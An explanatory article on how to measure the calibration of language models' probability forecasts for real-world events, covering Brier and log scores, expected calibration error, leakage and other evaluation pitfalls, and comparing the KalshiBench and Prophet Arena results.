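# Calibration of language-model probability forecasts for real-world events

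## What does it mean for a probability forecast to be calibrated?

A probability forecast is an estimate of how likely an event is, such as a 70% chance of rain tomorrow. A forecaster is calibrated if its probabilities match how often the events happen, so that about 70% of the events it puts at 70% occur. The idea comes from weather forecasting. Researchers now apply it to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, which will give a probability for almost any question about the future, from an election to a basketball game. Calibration is only one part of what makes a forecast good, and most published scores combine it with the other parts, so readers need to understand the measures before interpreting the results.

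### Questions, outcomes and forecasts

Most tests use binary questions, which have a Yes or No answer, such as "Will President Trump officially meet Emmanuel Macron in 2025?" A question resolves when its outcome is settled under rules fixed in advance, and researchers then record a 1 for Yes or a 0 for No. The base rate, the share of questions in a set that resolve Yes, can be far from one half. For example, Yang, Mahns and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, take their questions from prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. A single event such as the NBA championship yields a separate binary question for each of the thirty teams, and only one can resolve Yes.

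A tester gets a forecast from a language model by sending it the question, the resolution rules and usually some recent news. The model replies with a probability, often after a few paragraphs of reasoning. The forecasting platform Metaculus runs bots that work this way, using one standard prompt and a news search service. A base model is trained only to predict text. The models in everyday chatbots also go through preference tuning, which trains them further to give answers preferred by people or by a reward model trained to predict people's preferences. The probability a model states in its answer may differ from the probabilities it computes internally for words like "Yes", and researchers can test either.

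### Calibration and discrimination

*The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (Dawid, 1982) gives the standard definition. A forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 30% of the days when they put the chance of rain close to 30%, and likewise for every other value. A plot of the observed proportions against the stated probabilities is called a calibration curve or reliability diagram, and for a calibrated forecaster it lies on the diagonal. One attraction of this approach, as Dawid points out, is that nobody has to know the "true" probability of rain on a particular day, or even believe that there is one.

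*Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) gives an early example based on 85 rain forecasts. It rained on 7% of the occasions when the forecast was below 20%, and on only half of those when it was 80% or more. The forecasters could partly distinguish when rain was more likely, but their probabilities were too high.

A curve can miss the diagonal in several ways. Overconfidence means that the probabilities are too close to 0 or 1, so that, for example, events given a 5% probability happen 15% of the time and events given 95% happen 85% of the time. Underconfidence means that the probabilities are too close to 50%. A Yes bias means that the probabilities are too high at every level, so the whole curve lies below the diagonal. Brier's rain forecasts appear to show a Yes bias.

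For a worked example, suppose a forecaster answers 100 questions and uses only two numbers.

| Stated probability | Questions | Events that happened | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50 | 5 | 10% |
| 70% | 50 | 30 | 60% |

Both numbers are ten points too high. The usual summary of such gaps is the expected calibration error (ECE). Forecasts are grouped into bins by stated probability, and the ECE is the average absolute gap between a bin's mean forecast and its observed frequency, weighted by the number of forecasts in each bin. Here the ECE is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.10. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, trace the measure to Pakdaman Naeini and colleagues (2015) and Guo and colleagues (2017). Because the ECE doesn't show whether forecasts are too high or too low, a forecaster with a Yes bias and an overconfident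 one can have the same ECE, and the curve is needed to distinguish them.

A forecaster who says 35% to every question is perfectly calibrated, with an ECE of zero, because 35 of the 100 events happened. But these forecasts don't show which events were more likely than others. The forecaster in the table showed this ability, called discrimination, by separating a group of questions where 10% of the events happened from a group where 60% did. Brier warned that a good match between forecast and observed frequencies is not enough to show that forecasts are useful, and that the most useful ones tend to lie in the extreme classes. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, state the goal as making forecasts as sharp as possible, which here means as close to 0% or 100% as possible, while keeping them calibrated.

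The person who always says 35% is calibrated only on the full set. On the fifty questions that the first forecaster put at 20%, the events happened 10% of the time, so 35% was much too high. Calibration always depends on which questions are included, and a forecaster who is calibrated on a whole set can be badly miscalibrated on part of it.

### The Brier score and the log score

Neither calibration nor discrimination is enough by itself, so forecasting research mostly uses scores that depend on both. Accuracy, the share of questions on which the forecaster leaned the right way, is inadequate because it ignores how confident the forecaster was. Yang and colleagues give the example of an event with a 60% chance of happening. If Alice says 60% and Bob says 100%, both lean towards Yes and are right 60% of the time, although Bob's forecast is much worse.

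The Brier score is the mean squared difference between forecast and outcome. Lower is better: 0 is perfect, 1 is the worst possible, and always saying 50% scores 0.25. (Brier's original version added up the squared errors for both Yes and No, so it ran from 0 to 2. Scores on that scale need halving before anyone compares them with modern ones.)

What makes this score suitable is that exaggeration doesn't pay. Let *q* be the probability that an event happens and *p* the probability that the forecaster states. With probability *q* the outcome is 1 and the squared error is (1 − *p*)²; otherwise it is *p*². The expected score is therefore

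E(*p*) = *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*².

Differentiating with respect to *p* gives

E′(*p*) = −2*q*(1 − *p*) + 2(1 − *q*)*p* = 2(*p* − *q*).

This is zero only at *p* = *q*, and the second derivative is 2, so the expected score is lowest when the stated probability equals the true one. That lowest score is *q*(1 − *q*), and stating any other *p* adds (*p* − *q*)². Alice's expected score is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, and Bob's is 0.24 + 0.4² = 0.40.

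A scoring rule is proper if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they truly believe. Gneiting and Raftery credit the term to Winkler and Murphy (1968). A score based on the absolute difference between forecast and outcome, instead of the squared difference, is not proper. For an event with a 70% chance, a forecast of 70% has an expected error of 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42, while a forecast of 100% has an expected error of 0.30. ECE is not proper either. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that a forecaster can push it towards zero by repeating the overall average.

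The other common proper rule is the log score, which Gneiting and Raftery trace to Good (1952). Written as a penalty, it is −ln *p* if the event happens and −ln(1 − *p*) if it does not. The derivative of its expected value is (*p* − *q*)/(*p*(1 − *p*)), which again is zero only at *p* = *q*. The two rules differ most for forecasts near 0% or 100%. If an event does not happen, forecasts of 99% and 99.9% have Brier penalties of 0.980 and 0.998, but log penalties of 4.6 and 6.9. A forecast of 100% has an infinite log penalty. Peer scores in Metaculus tournaments are essentially differences in log scores, so a slightly overconfident bot can lose many points on one question.

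### What the Brier score is made of

The meteorologist Allan Murphy showed how to take the Brier score apart in *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score* (1973). Group the questions by stated probability. In group *k*, let *p*ₖ be that probability, *o*ₖ the observed frequency and *w*ₖ the group's share of all questions, and let *ō* be the base rate. By the same algebra as above, the mean squared error within a group is (*p*ₖ − *o*ₖ)² + *o*ₖ(1 − *o*ₖ). Averaging over the groups and rearranging the second part gives

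Brier = Σ *w*ₖ(*p*ₖ − *o*ₖ)² − Σ *w*ₖ(*o*ₖ − *ō*)² + *ō*(1 − *ō*),

or in words, calibration error minus discrimination plus outcome uncertainty. The split is exact when all the forecasts in a group are identical; with bins that lump different forecasts together, small extra terms appear.

Here is how it works out for the forecaster in the table:

- Calibration error: 0.5 × 0.10² + 0.5 × 0.10² = 0.010
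- Discrimination: 0.5 × (0.10 − 0.35)² + 0.5 × (0.60 − 0.35)² = 0.0625
- Outcome uncertainty: 0.35 × 0.65 = 0.2275

The miscalibrated forecaster's Brier score is therefore 0.010 − 0.0625 + 0.2275 = 0.175. Averaging the 100 squared errors gives the same figure. A forecaster who always says 35% has no calibration error but also no discrimination, and scores 0.2275. Lower scores are better, so the miscalibrated forecaster did better.

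Murphy called the terms reliability, resolution and uncertainty, but "reliability" is confusing because a lower value is better. *Measures of predictive accuracy, miscalibration and discrimination* (2026) uses names closer to the ones here and extends the split to a family of scores that, for yes-or-no questions, includes the log score. The calibration term differs from ECE, although a footnote in Yang and colleagues equates them. ECE averages the absolute gaps, while the calibration term averages their squares, which is why the example has an ECE of 0.10 and a calibration term of 0.010.

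Because calibration errors are squared, a forecaster who is off by ten points on every question, which most people would call poor calibration, loses only 0.010 on the Brier score. Differences between forecasters on a Brier leaderboard can therefore come almost entirely from discrimination, and a good rank is weak evidence of good calibration. Some papers report the terms separately. *CHAIN* (2026), which describes a forecasting system built on language models, reports a calibration term of 0.014 for the system and 0.045 for a model prompted directly. The system also had better discrimination.

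Outcome uncertainty does not depend on the forecaster. Someone who knows nothing about basketball and gives each of the thirty NBA teams a one-in-thirty chance of the title will get a Brier score of 0.032, which looks much better than the 0.175 of the forecaster in the table. Gneiting and Raftery warn that scores are directly comparable only on exactly the same set of forecasts. A partial remedy is the Brier skill score, which is 1 minus the ratio of the forecaster's Brier score to that of a reference forecast, typically the base rate. The forecaster in the table has a skill score of 1 − 0.175/0.2275 = 0.23, and the NBA forecaster has a skill score of zero. The comparison puts forecasters at a slight disadvantage, because the base rate of a set of questions is known exactly only after they have all resolved.

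Yang and colleagues use a betting example to show why calibration matters in addition to discrimination. One forecaster gives only 0% or 100% and is wrong one time in a hundred, for a Brier score of 0.01. Another gives 0% a quarter of the time and 67% otherwise, and is perfectly calibrated but has a worse Brier score of 0.167. A cautious bettor, for whom losing everything is infinitely bad, is still better off with the second forecaster, because anyone who believes the first will stake everything on a supposed certainty and eventually lose it. The argument holds only if the bettor takes "100%" literally. If the bettor reads 100% as 99% and 0% as 1%, the first forecaster becomes calibrated too, and far more useful than the second. The meteorologists Zhu and Ebert make the more general point that statistical adjustment can, in principle, always correct poor calibration after the fact, but cannot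 supply discrimination that the forecasts lack.

### How much of a gap is noise?

Even if every event in a group has a 70% chance, the share that happens will usually differ somewhat from 70%. Over fifty independent questions, the standard error of that share is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 50) = 0.065, or about 6.5 percentage points. The ten-point gap in the table's 70% group is about one and a half standard errors, and the gap in the 20% group is a little under two. Neither gap is strong evidence of miscalibration by itself, but together they are more persuasive because fewer events happened than forecast in both groups. The forecasts implied 45 events across the two groups and 35 happened, a difference of about 2.3 standard errors.

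Chance gaps also inflate ECE. It uses the absolute value of each gap, so a bin that is too high by luck cannot cancel one that is too low. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who stated the same probabilities as in the table would still have an ECE of about 0.05 on average. Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020) demonstrated the inflation in a simulation in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*. They drew 200 predictions from a model that was calibrated by construction, computed ECE with 15 equal-width bins, and repeated this a million times. The computed ECE was systematically well above zero, and they found that the upward bias is most severe for perfectly calibrated models.

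Using fewer bins reduces the noise but can hide real errors. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) points out that opposite errors within one bin can cancel out. If events forecast at 61% happen 71% of the time, and an equal number forecast at 69% happen 59% of the time, a bin from 60% to 70% has an average forecast and an observed frequency of 65%, so it shows no error. Roelofs and colleagues recommend bins with equal numbers of forecasts, which gave less biased estimates than bins of equal width. Another option, which *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (2026) describes as more stable, is to fit a rising curve to the outcomes by a fixed rule instead of choosing bins by hand.

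On a benchmark of 300 questions, with forecasts spread evenly over ten bins, even a perfect forecaster would have an expected ECE of nearly 0.06. A difference between 0.04 and 0.07 is therefore little evidence that one forecaster is better calibrated than another. Questions that depend on the same election or match are not independent, and often carry less information than the same number of independent questions.

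### Probability of Yes, or confidence in the answer?

"Calibration" can refer to either of two numbers, and some published papers confuse them. One is the probability that the question resolves Yes. The other is the forecaster's confidence in the chosen answer, which for a binary question never needs to fall below 50%. For example, a 20% probability of Yes is the same forecast as 80% confidence in No. Researchers compute ECE on either number, but the results have different meanings.

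When the forecasts in the table are read as confidence, the forecaster was 80% sure of No on fifty questions and right on 90% of them, and 70% sure of Yes on the other fifty and right on 60%. Average confidence and average accuracy were both 75%, so comparing these averages hides the ten-point bias toward Yes. A point below the diagonal always means overconfidence on a plot of confidence, but on a plot of the probability of Yes, a point below the diagonal at 20% means that the forecaster was not confident enough in No.

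Problems arise when a forecast confuses the probability that the answer is "yes" with the forecaster's confidence in its own answer. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nel, 2025) tested five models on 300 questions from the prediction market Kalshi. Each model had to give a yes-or-no answer and a number from 0 to 100. The prompt defined the number as confidence that the answer is "yes", but then added that a model that is 70% confident should be correct about 70% of the time, which describes confidence in its own answer. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, with extended reasoning, evidently used the second meaning, since it answered "no" 231 times but gave a number below 50% only once.

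The paper's calibration figures nevertheless treat the model's confidence in its answer as a probability of Yes. For GPT-5.2, the column labelled accuracy in the calibration data adds up to about 121 questions, which is how many resolved Yes, but the model answered 196 correctly. This error produces GPT-5.2's ECE of 0.395, the worst of the five models, which the paper takes as evidence that extended reasoning harms calibration. GPT-5.2's average confidence was 80.1% and its accuracy was 65.3%, so it was substantially overconfident, by about 15 points. The ECE for confidence in the answer must be at least as large as this gap, but these figures don't show an error of 40 points.

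The models also did not all respond to the prompt with the same kind of number. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 answered "no" 191 times and gave a number below 50% on 177 questions, so its numbers seem to be mostly probabilities of Yes. Its ECE of 0.120 and GPT-5.2's 0.395 therefore measure different things, and the threefold difference between them does not show a difference in calibration.

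## How are language models tested on events whose outcomes they cannot know?

Researchers test language models' forecasts in two ways. In a live test, they collect forecasts before the outcomes are known and wait for the questions to resolve. In a backtest, they use questions that have already resolved and try to restrict the model to earlier information. Live tests are slow, since a forecast about an event a year away takes a year to score. A backtest gives a result the same day, but the result means little if later information reaches the model. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel et al., 2025) documents many ways this happens.

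Backtests are also running short of questions. A fair question has to resolve after the model's knowledge cutoff, the date its training data ends. Developers now release models sooner after that date, and a comparison of several models can use only questions that resolved after the latest cutoff. That leaves few questions, mostly short-term ones, and Paleka and colleagues warn that success on these may not carry over to longer-term questions.

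### Three live tests

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which Karger, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *ForecastBench*, designed around two kinds of question. Dataset questions come from templates filled in from public data series. One example is whether the Philippines will have more riots over a 30-day period than its average for the previous 360 days. Market questions come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms such as Polymarket and Metaculus. Software draws a new set every two weeks. A dataset question asks for up to eight forecasts, for dates from a week to ten years ahead, while a market question asks for one. The first sets had 1,000 questions, and half of those were pairs of other questions combined. By late 2025 a round had 250 questions of each kind, according to Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, in *How well can large language models predict the future?*

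Because models released at different times answer different questions, the institute adjusts Brier scores for question difficulty. On the main leaderboard, the difficulty of a market question is the squared error of the market price on the day forecasts were due. For dataset questions, difficulty is the question's effect in a regression that also estimates an effect for each forecaster. The institute subtracts the difficulty from each squared error and adds back an average. In March 2026 it began publishing the result as a Brier Index, (1 − √Brier) × 100%. A perfect forecaster scores 100% on this index, and one that always answers 50% scores 50%.

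Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculates the superforecasters' index on 57 market questions. Subtracting the market's Brier score of 0.1003 from their score of 0.0830 gives an adjusted score of −0.0173. Adding the average difficulty of 0.0769 gives 0.0596, which corresponds to an index of 75.6%. The same forecasts had an index of 80.3% four months earlier because the average difficulty was lower then. Index values from different dates are therefore not comparable.

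In *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds introduced the index as strictly proper. A reader pointed out that on a single question it reduces to the absolute error, which is not proper, and the Forecasting Research Institute conceded the mistake. The mistake doesn't affect the rankings, because taking the square root of an average Brier score doesn't change the order.

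In FutureEval, Metaculus staff write and curate the questions, largely avoiding the entertainment questions common on prediction markets. Metaculus runs standard bots, and outside developers enter their own in tournaments. In a tournament in the second quarter of 2025, Metaculus released about 50 questions a week, one at a time, and kept each open for only two hours. The spring 2026 tournament had 173 bots and 297 scored questions. Ten Pro forecasters answered 99 of the same questions, and Metaculus hid their forecasts so that no bot could copy them. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the field has since grown to 274 bots.

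FutureEval ranks forecasters by peer scores, which compare log scores on the same question. If one bot gives an event an 80% chance, another gives it 60% and the event happens, the first bot gains ln 0.8 − ln 0.6 = 0.29, which Metaculus multiplies by 100 to give 29 points. If the event does not happen, the first bot loses 69 points. The comparison removes much of the effect of question difficulty, but two bots with identical forecasts score zero against each other even if both are badly calibrated.

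The standard FutureEval prompt tells the model that good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo. This could lower the probabilities the model gives to change, so a calibration curve from these bots reflects the prompt and the news service as well as the model.

Prophet Arena, the benchmark of Yang and colleagues, takes its events from live prediction markets and treats the market price as another forecaster to compare with the models. It gives every model the same background information, including news, to separate a model's judgment from its skill at finding information. This design does not test search, which *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on a forecasting system, calls arguably the most critical component of effective forecasting. A model that is calibrated on supplied news may not be calibrated when it has to search for itself. *AIA Forecaster* also questions the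 relevance of some live questions, such as those on chess ratings in ForecastBench and podcast rankings in FutureEval.

None of the three headline scores isolates calibration. Researchers have to compute it from the individual forecasts and outcomes, and the samples can be small. Of the 99 questions that bots and Pros shared in spring 2026, only 63 were binary. On 63 questions, with forecasts spread evenly over ten bins, even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would have an expected calibration error (ECE) of about 0.13 on average.

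### Leaked outcomes

Leakage occurs when information about an outcome reaches a model that is not supposed to have it, and it makes extreme forecasts look more justified than they are. Suppose a model assigns a 95% probability to each of 100 events. For 60 of them, nothing has leaked, and 48 (80%) happen. The outcomes of the other 40 have leaked, and all 40 happen. In total, 88% of the events happen, so the model looks overconfident by 7 percentage points when its real forecasts are overconfident by 15. Leakage can also make a model look underconfident, if the model has partly memorized an outcome and gives it only 70%.

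A model may have seen an event's outcome in its training data even if the event came after its stated knowledge cutoff. Developers publish cutoffs to warn users about outdated answers, and don't guarantee that the model has seen nothing later. A version of OpenAI's GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023 responded that it had no record of a meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi in 2023. When Paleka and colleagues stated in the prompt that its cutoff was November 2023, it gave the correct date, November 15. They add that this could have been a guess, because newspapers in October were already discussing a possible visit.

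Date-restricted web searches also leak information about later events. Paleka and colleagues searched for Nihon Hidankyo, the winner of the October 2024 Nobel Peace Prize, and restricted the results to January to September of that year. The results included a page dated January 14 that mentioned the prize. Later events can also affect rankings, even when every page predates the cutoff. Results for "wuhan" limited to dates before December 2018 prominently featured the city's Institute of Virology.

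The choice of questions can also reveal the answers. Suppose a 2025 backtest includes a 2021 question about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so in 2025 the only answer anyone could have confirmed was No. A model that detects it is in a backtest can infer this without forecasting. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one published dataset, and at least 10% in another, allowed this kind of shortcut.

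Questions that a language model writes from old news articles have a different problem, because news mostly covers things that happened. One such question was whether a body would be found in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit. One was, but a sensible forecaster would have put the chance near zero. On a set of questions like this, good forecasts look much too low, and a forecaster's bias toward Yes can go unnoticed. To measure how well the wording alone predicts the answer, Paleka and colleagues trained a small 2021 language model to answer without any news. It was right on over 80% of the binary questions in one news-based dataset, where guessing would get 50%. On questions from Metaculus and Manifold, which people had written in advance, it was right on only 55% and 59%, respectively.

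### Telling a model to forget

If a model could ignore what it knows, researchers could backtest it on decades of old questions. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether nine models could do this, using 477 binary questions from Metaculus tournaments. They report that 201 of the questions resolved before the earliest model cutoff and 276 after the latest. They told the models to use only knowledge from before January 1, 2023. If the instruction worked, the models would do about equally well on both sets.

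Without the instruction, the models had much better Brier scores on the older questions, and the instruction closed only 48% of that gap. The paper's headline figure of 52% is the share of the gap that remained. The remaining difference in Brier score was 0.064 for ordinary models and 0.086 for the three trained to reason at length.

Two checks suggest that the difference did not arise simply because the older questions were easier. Human forecasts made on Metaculus in the first two weeks of each question had a Brier score of 0.232 on the older set and 0.243 on the newer one, a much smaller difference. Li and colleagues also compared two models on questions from the last quarter of 2024. GPT-5.1, with a cutoff in September 2024, scored 0.204. DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data ran to about the end of that quarter, scored 0.136, although it was slightly worse than GPT-5.1 on questions whose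 outcomes neither model could know.

The questions were not sorted perfectly. One question in the newer set was whether there would be a ceasefire between Israel and Lebanon by January 1, 2025, and the Gemini model that answered it had a listed cutoff of January 2025. Such an error would make the measured gap too small, so it doesn't weaken the conclusion.

Reading the models' reasoning would not have exposed the problem. In models trained to reason at length, 98.8% of the written explanations did not mention later events, yet these models had the larger gap. Some leaks were obvious, such as when Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a 100% chance that a new country would join NATO in 2023 and cited ratifications it was not supposed to know about. When asked whether a country would sign the Artemis Accords on space exploration in June 2025, which it really could not know, it gave a 67% chance, and the question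 resolved No.

Li and colleagues report Brier scores rather than calibration curves, so their results do not show how much of the gap comes from calibration and how much from discrimination. They do show that distortion is likely to be greatest on questions about politics and geopolitics, where the instruction closed only 33% of the gap, compared with 91% on business questions. This may be because models memorize heavily reported events more thoroughly.

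Li and colleagues recommend using only questions that resolve after every tested model's cutoff. Paleka and colleagues go further on several points:

- The model's release date is a safer limit than its stated cutoff, or researchers can leave a gap of a few months after the cutoff.
- A question belongs in a backtest only if researchers could by now have confirmed any of its possible answers.
- Searches should run on an archive with reliable dates and use a ranking method without later knowledge, such as simple word matching, even though this finds worse results.

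*All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) describes a more elaborate method, which splits a model's rationale into separate claims, checks when each became known, and bases the final forecast only on claims that pass this date check. This should catch leaks that appear in the rationale. But Li and colleagues found that their models benefited from knowledge that never appeared in the reasoning, so the method may not catch the rest. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) instead proposes measuring the leakage and adjusting the scores for it.

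### Copied market prices

Live tests rule out leaked outcomes, but a model can still copy other people's forecasts. Models on ForecastBench's tournament leaderboard can receive a market price in their prompt, usually the price from ten days before forecasts are due. Bastani and colleagues found that forecasts by OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it received and matched them exactly on 26 of 122 questions.

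ForecastBench runs its own baseline models on the same questions with and without the market price to show how much the price improves their forecasts. By Dominus's calculation, their median Brier Index on market questions is 51.5% without the price and 68.1% with it. Submitting the price unchanged would score 70.9%, so the models' adjustments make the market's forecasts slightly worse.

A model that stays close to the market price inherits the market's calibration, including any biases. Because market prices are usually accurate, the model will tend to look better calibrated than it would without them. About half of ForecastBench's market questions also have a price within five percentage points of 0% or 100%. Expected calibration error on the market questions therefore depends heavily on events with nearly certain outcomes, according to the price, and is less informative about forecasts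 in the middle of the range.

Leaving the market price out of the prompt may not be enough, because a model with web access can look it up. Hiding the human forecasts, as Metaculus does with those of its Pros, is more reliable. Paleka and colleagues suggest instead showing the model the market price and measuring only how much the model improves on it. That works well for accuracy, but a calibration curve would still consist largely of the market's forecasts unless researchers separately examined the questions where the model differed from the price.

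### Questions that resolve early

Scoring only the questions that have resolved so far gives too much weight to events that happened early. Suppose 100 questions each ask whether some event will happen within a year, and each event has a 30% chance, spread evenly over the year. After six months, about 15 events have happened and their questions have resolved Yes. The other 85 or so are still open, because none can resolve No until the year ends. If only the resolved questions are scored, a forecaster who correctly said 30% every time appears to have given 30% to events that happened 100% of the time.

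In a real test, questions with other deadlines weaken the effect, but it still makes forecasts look too low and can hide a bias toward Yes. The effect reverses for questions about whether something will last, such as whether a prime minister will still be in office in December, because these can resolve early only as No. Testers can avoid the problem by grouping questions by deadline and scoring each group only after its deadline has passed, including the questions that resolved early.

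ForecastBench's dataset questions largely avoid the problem because they resolve on fixed dates. For market questions that were still open, Karger and colleagues originally scored each forecast by its squared distance from the latest crowd forecast. This keeps slow questions in the ranking, but it measures agreement with the crowd rather than calibration, which requires outcomes. It also puts open questions on a different scale from resolved ones. If the crowd's probability *c* is exactly right, a forecast *f* has an expected Brier score of (*f* − *c*)² + *c*(1 − *c*), but the substitute score omits *c*(1 − *c*).

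Even with careful scoring, long-range forecasts are slow to test. A ten-year forecast made in 2024, for example, cannot contribute to a calibration curve until 2034. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* points out that only a fraction of the benchmark's questions have resolved, and that these are mostly dataset questions and questions with short horizons. The point is sound, although Good Judgment sells superforecasting services and so has an interest in how models compare with human forecasters.

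### Related questions and wrong resolutions

Related questions can greatly reduce the effective size of a test. Suppose a test has 300 questions in 30 groups of ten, and the outcomes within each group have a correlation of 0.2. The test then estimates the average gap between forecasts and outcomes only about as precisely as 107 independent questions would (300 / (1 + 9 × 0.2) ≈ 107). ForecastBench's eight forecasts on one data series clearly overlap in this way.

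Correlation between outcomes makes calibration estimates noisier without biasing them in a predictable direction, but the error in a single test can be large. Paleka and colleagues give an example in which a hidden fair coin determines whether a long series of other coins will land heads two thirds or one third of the time. Before any of them land, the right forecast for each is 50%. If the hidden coin favors heads, a forecaster who gambled on that and always said 67% will look perfectly calibrated, while one who correctly said 50% will look 17 points too low.

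The gambler will also have the better average log score, −0.64 against −0.69. If the hidden coin had landed the other way, the gambler would have scored −0.87, but then someone who always said 33% would have won. In forecasts about politics, a presidential election can have the same effect as the hidden coin. When many bots enter a tournament, the winner may be one that was overconfident in the direction that happened to be right. Paleka and colleagues recommend testing over several separate periods and moving the forecast date each time, so that one election cannot affect every result.

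Incorrect resolutions affect both live tests and backtests, and they shift the calibration curve in the opposite direction from leakage. Paleka and colleagues cite an error rate of 1–5% for questions resolved by an automated search system. If 3% of outcomes are recorded wrongly, events with a true probability of 99% will appear to happen only 0.97 × 0.99 + 0.03 × 0.01 = 96% of the time, and a perfect forecaster will look overconfident. Under the log score, cautious forecasts also gain an advantage from such errors. When true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and a share *η* of outcomes is wrong, Paleka and colleagues show that the best caps on forecasts are 2*η*/(1 + 2*η*) away from 0 and 1. With 3% errors, this keeps forecasts between 5.7% and 94.3%.

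## Do events happen as often as language models say they will?

In late 2025, two papers tested language models' calibration on questions from the prediction market Kalshi and reached nearly opposite conclusions. Nel reported that all five models on the KalshiBench benchmark were systematically overconfident, while Yang and colleagues reported small calibration errors for many of the 23 models and variants on Prophet Arena. Much of the difference comes from what information the models received and how the researchers calculated the errors.

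### KalshiBench

Nel drew 300 questions at random from those that resolved after October 1, 2025, the latest knowledge cutoff among the models. The questions resolved within 46 days, and 40% resolved Yes. Sports made up 28% of them and politics 18%. Nel gave the models each question and its description, without news or market prices, and instructed them to be calibrated.

Some models gave their confidence in their own answer instead of the probability of Yes, so the published calibration curves and ECEs are unreliable. A model's average confidence can still be fairly compared with its accuracy, because Nel counts any number below 50% as its complement (30% becomes 70%), which gives the same result whichever way the model understood the prompt.

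| Model | Average confidence | Accuracy | Gap (points) | Wrong when over 90% confident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 73.8% | 69.3% | 4.5 | 20.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 73.7% | 64.3% | 9.4 | 14.7% |
| Kimi-K2 | 79.4% | 67.1% | 12.3 | 31.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 80.1% | 65.3% | 14.8 | 27.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | 81.7% | 65.7% | 16.0 | 32.4% |

All five models were more confident than accurate. The standard error of each accuracy figure is a little under three points, so Claude's gap between confidence and accuracy could be chance, but the other models' gaps are between three and six standard errors. The last column shows the problem most clearly, since a calibrated forecaster who is over 90% confident is wrong less than 10% of the time. GPT-5.2 was right on about 72% of the questions where its confidence was above 90%. Nel's headline figures for this top bin are much worse, but the 34% given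 as GPT-5.2's accuracy is the share of questions that resolved Yes.

Always forecasting the base rate of 40% would give a Brier score of 0.241 on these questions. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.227, a skill score of 0.057, and Nel reports that the other four models did worse than the base rate, with scores from 0.339 to 0.433. The same confusion about the prompt affects those four scores. If GPT-5.2's numbers represent confidence in its own answer, its published error rates imply a Brier score of roughly 0.25 instead of 0.433. That is about as good as the base rate, still a poor result for a model that used about two million tokens on 300 questions.

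Claude's numbers were mostly probabilities of Yes, so its Brier score can be split into the parts described earlier. The calibration error is 0.020, the discrimination is 0.034 and the outcome uncertainty is 0.241. With this many questions and ten bins, chance alone would add about 0.007 to the calibration error. Without any calibration error, Claude would still have scored 0.207, because it was not very good at separating events that happened from events that didn't.

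Nel also concludes that extended reasoning harms calibration, but the evidence for this is weak. The three models that the paper describes as using extended or enhanced reasoning (GPT-5.2, Qwen3 and Kimi-K2) have the three largest gaps in the table, but the five models come from five developers and differ in many other ways. Prophet Arena ran a better test by comparing the same model with more and less reasoning.

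### Prophet Arena

Yang and colleagues evaluated forecasts on 1,367 events that resolved before October 11, 2025. The events contained 72,136 binary markets, and 76% of the events were about sports. Every model received the latest Kalshi prices and the same news, which GPT-4o had collected from the web. The researchers left out forecasts made in the three hours before an event resolved, when access to breaking news matters more than judgment.

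| Forecaster | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 0.030 | 0.188 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 0.036 | 0.188 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.041 | 0.194 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 0.042 | 0.184 |
| Grok 4 | 0.043 | 0.189 |
| Kimi-K2 | 0.048 | 0.197 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.060 | 0.219 |
| Market price | 0.069 | 0.187 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.118 | 0.234 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.165 | 0.303 |

Most of the models had an expected calibration error (ECE) below 0.07. DeepSeek-R1 had the worst ECE and the worst Brier score, which was higher than the 0.25 it would have received by always forecasting 50%. Yang and colleagues found that its calibration curve differed from that of OpenAI's o3, the best-calibrated model, mainly below 10% and above 90%, where o3 was almost always right. Models make many of their forecasts in those two ranges, so errors there have a large effect on the average.

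More reasoning made almost no difference to calibration. GPT-5 had an ECE of 0.036 with minimal reasoning, 0.044 with medium and 0.042 with high. Gemini 2.5 Flash had an ECE of 0.067 with reasoning on and 0.073 with it off. Model size did not matter much either. o3 had a lower ECE than the smaller o3-mini (0.030 against 0.046), but Llama 4 Maverick had a slightly higher one than the smaller Llama 4 Scout (0.067 against 0.060).

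Small differences in this table mean little, because a model's ECE can change a lot with the choice of events. For a separate experiment, Yang and colleagues ran five of the models with the usual prompt on a random subset of 100 events. GPT-5 and Grok 4 had nearly equal ECEs on the full set, 0.042 and 0.043, but on the subset they had 0.020 and 0.117. Llama 4 Scout's ECE was 0.060 on the full set and 0.153 on the subset.

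### Why the two benchmarks disagree

Models on Prophet Arena, unlike those on KalshiBench, could see the market price, so Prophet Arena tests a model and a market together. Yang and colleagues found that models given only market data had, on average, Brier scores almost as good as those of models given both market data and news.

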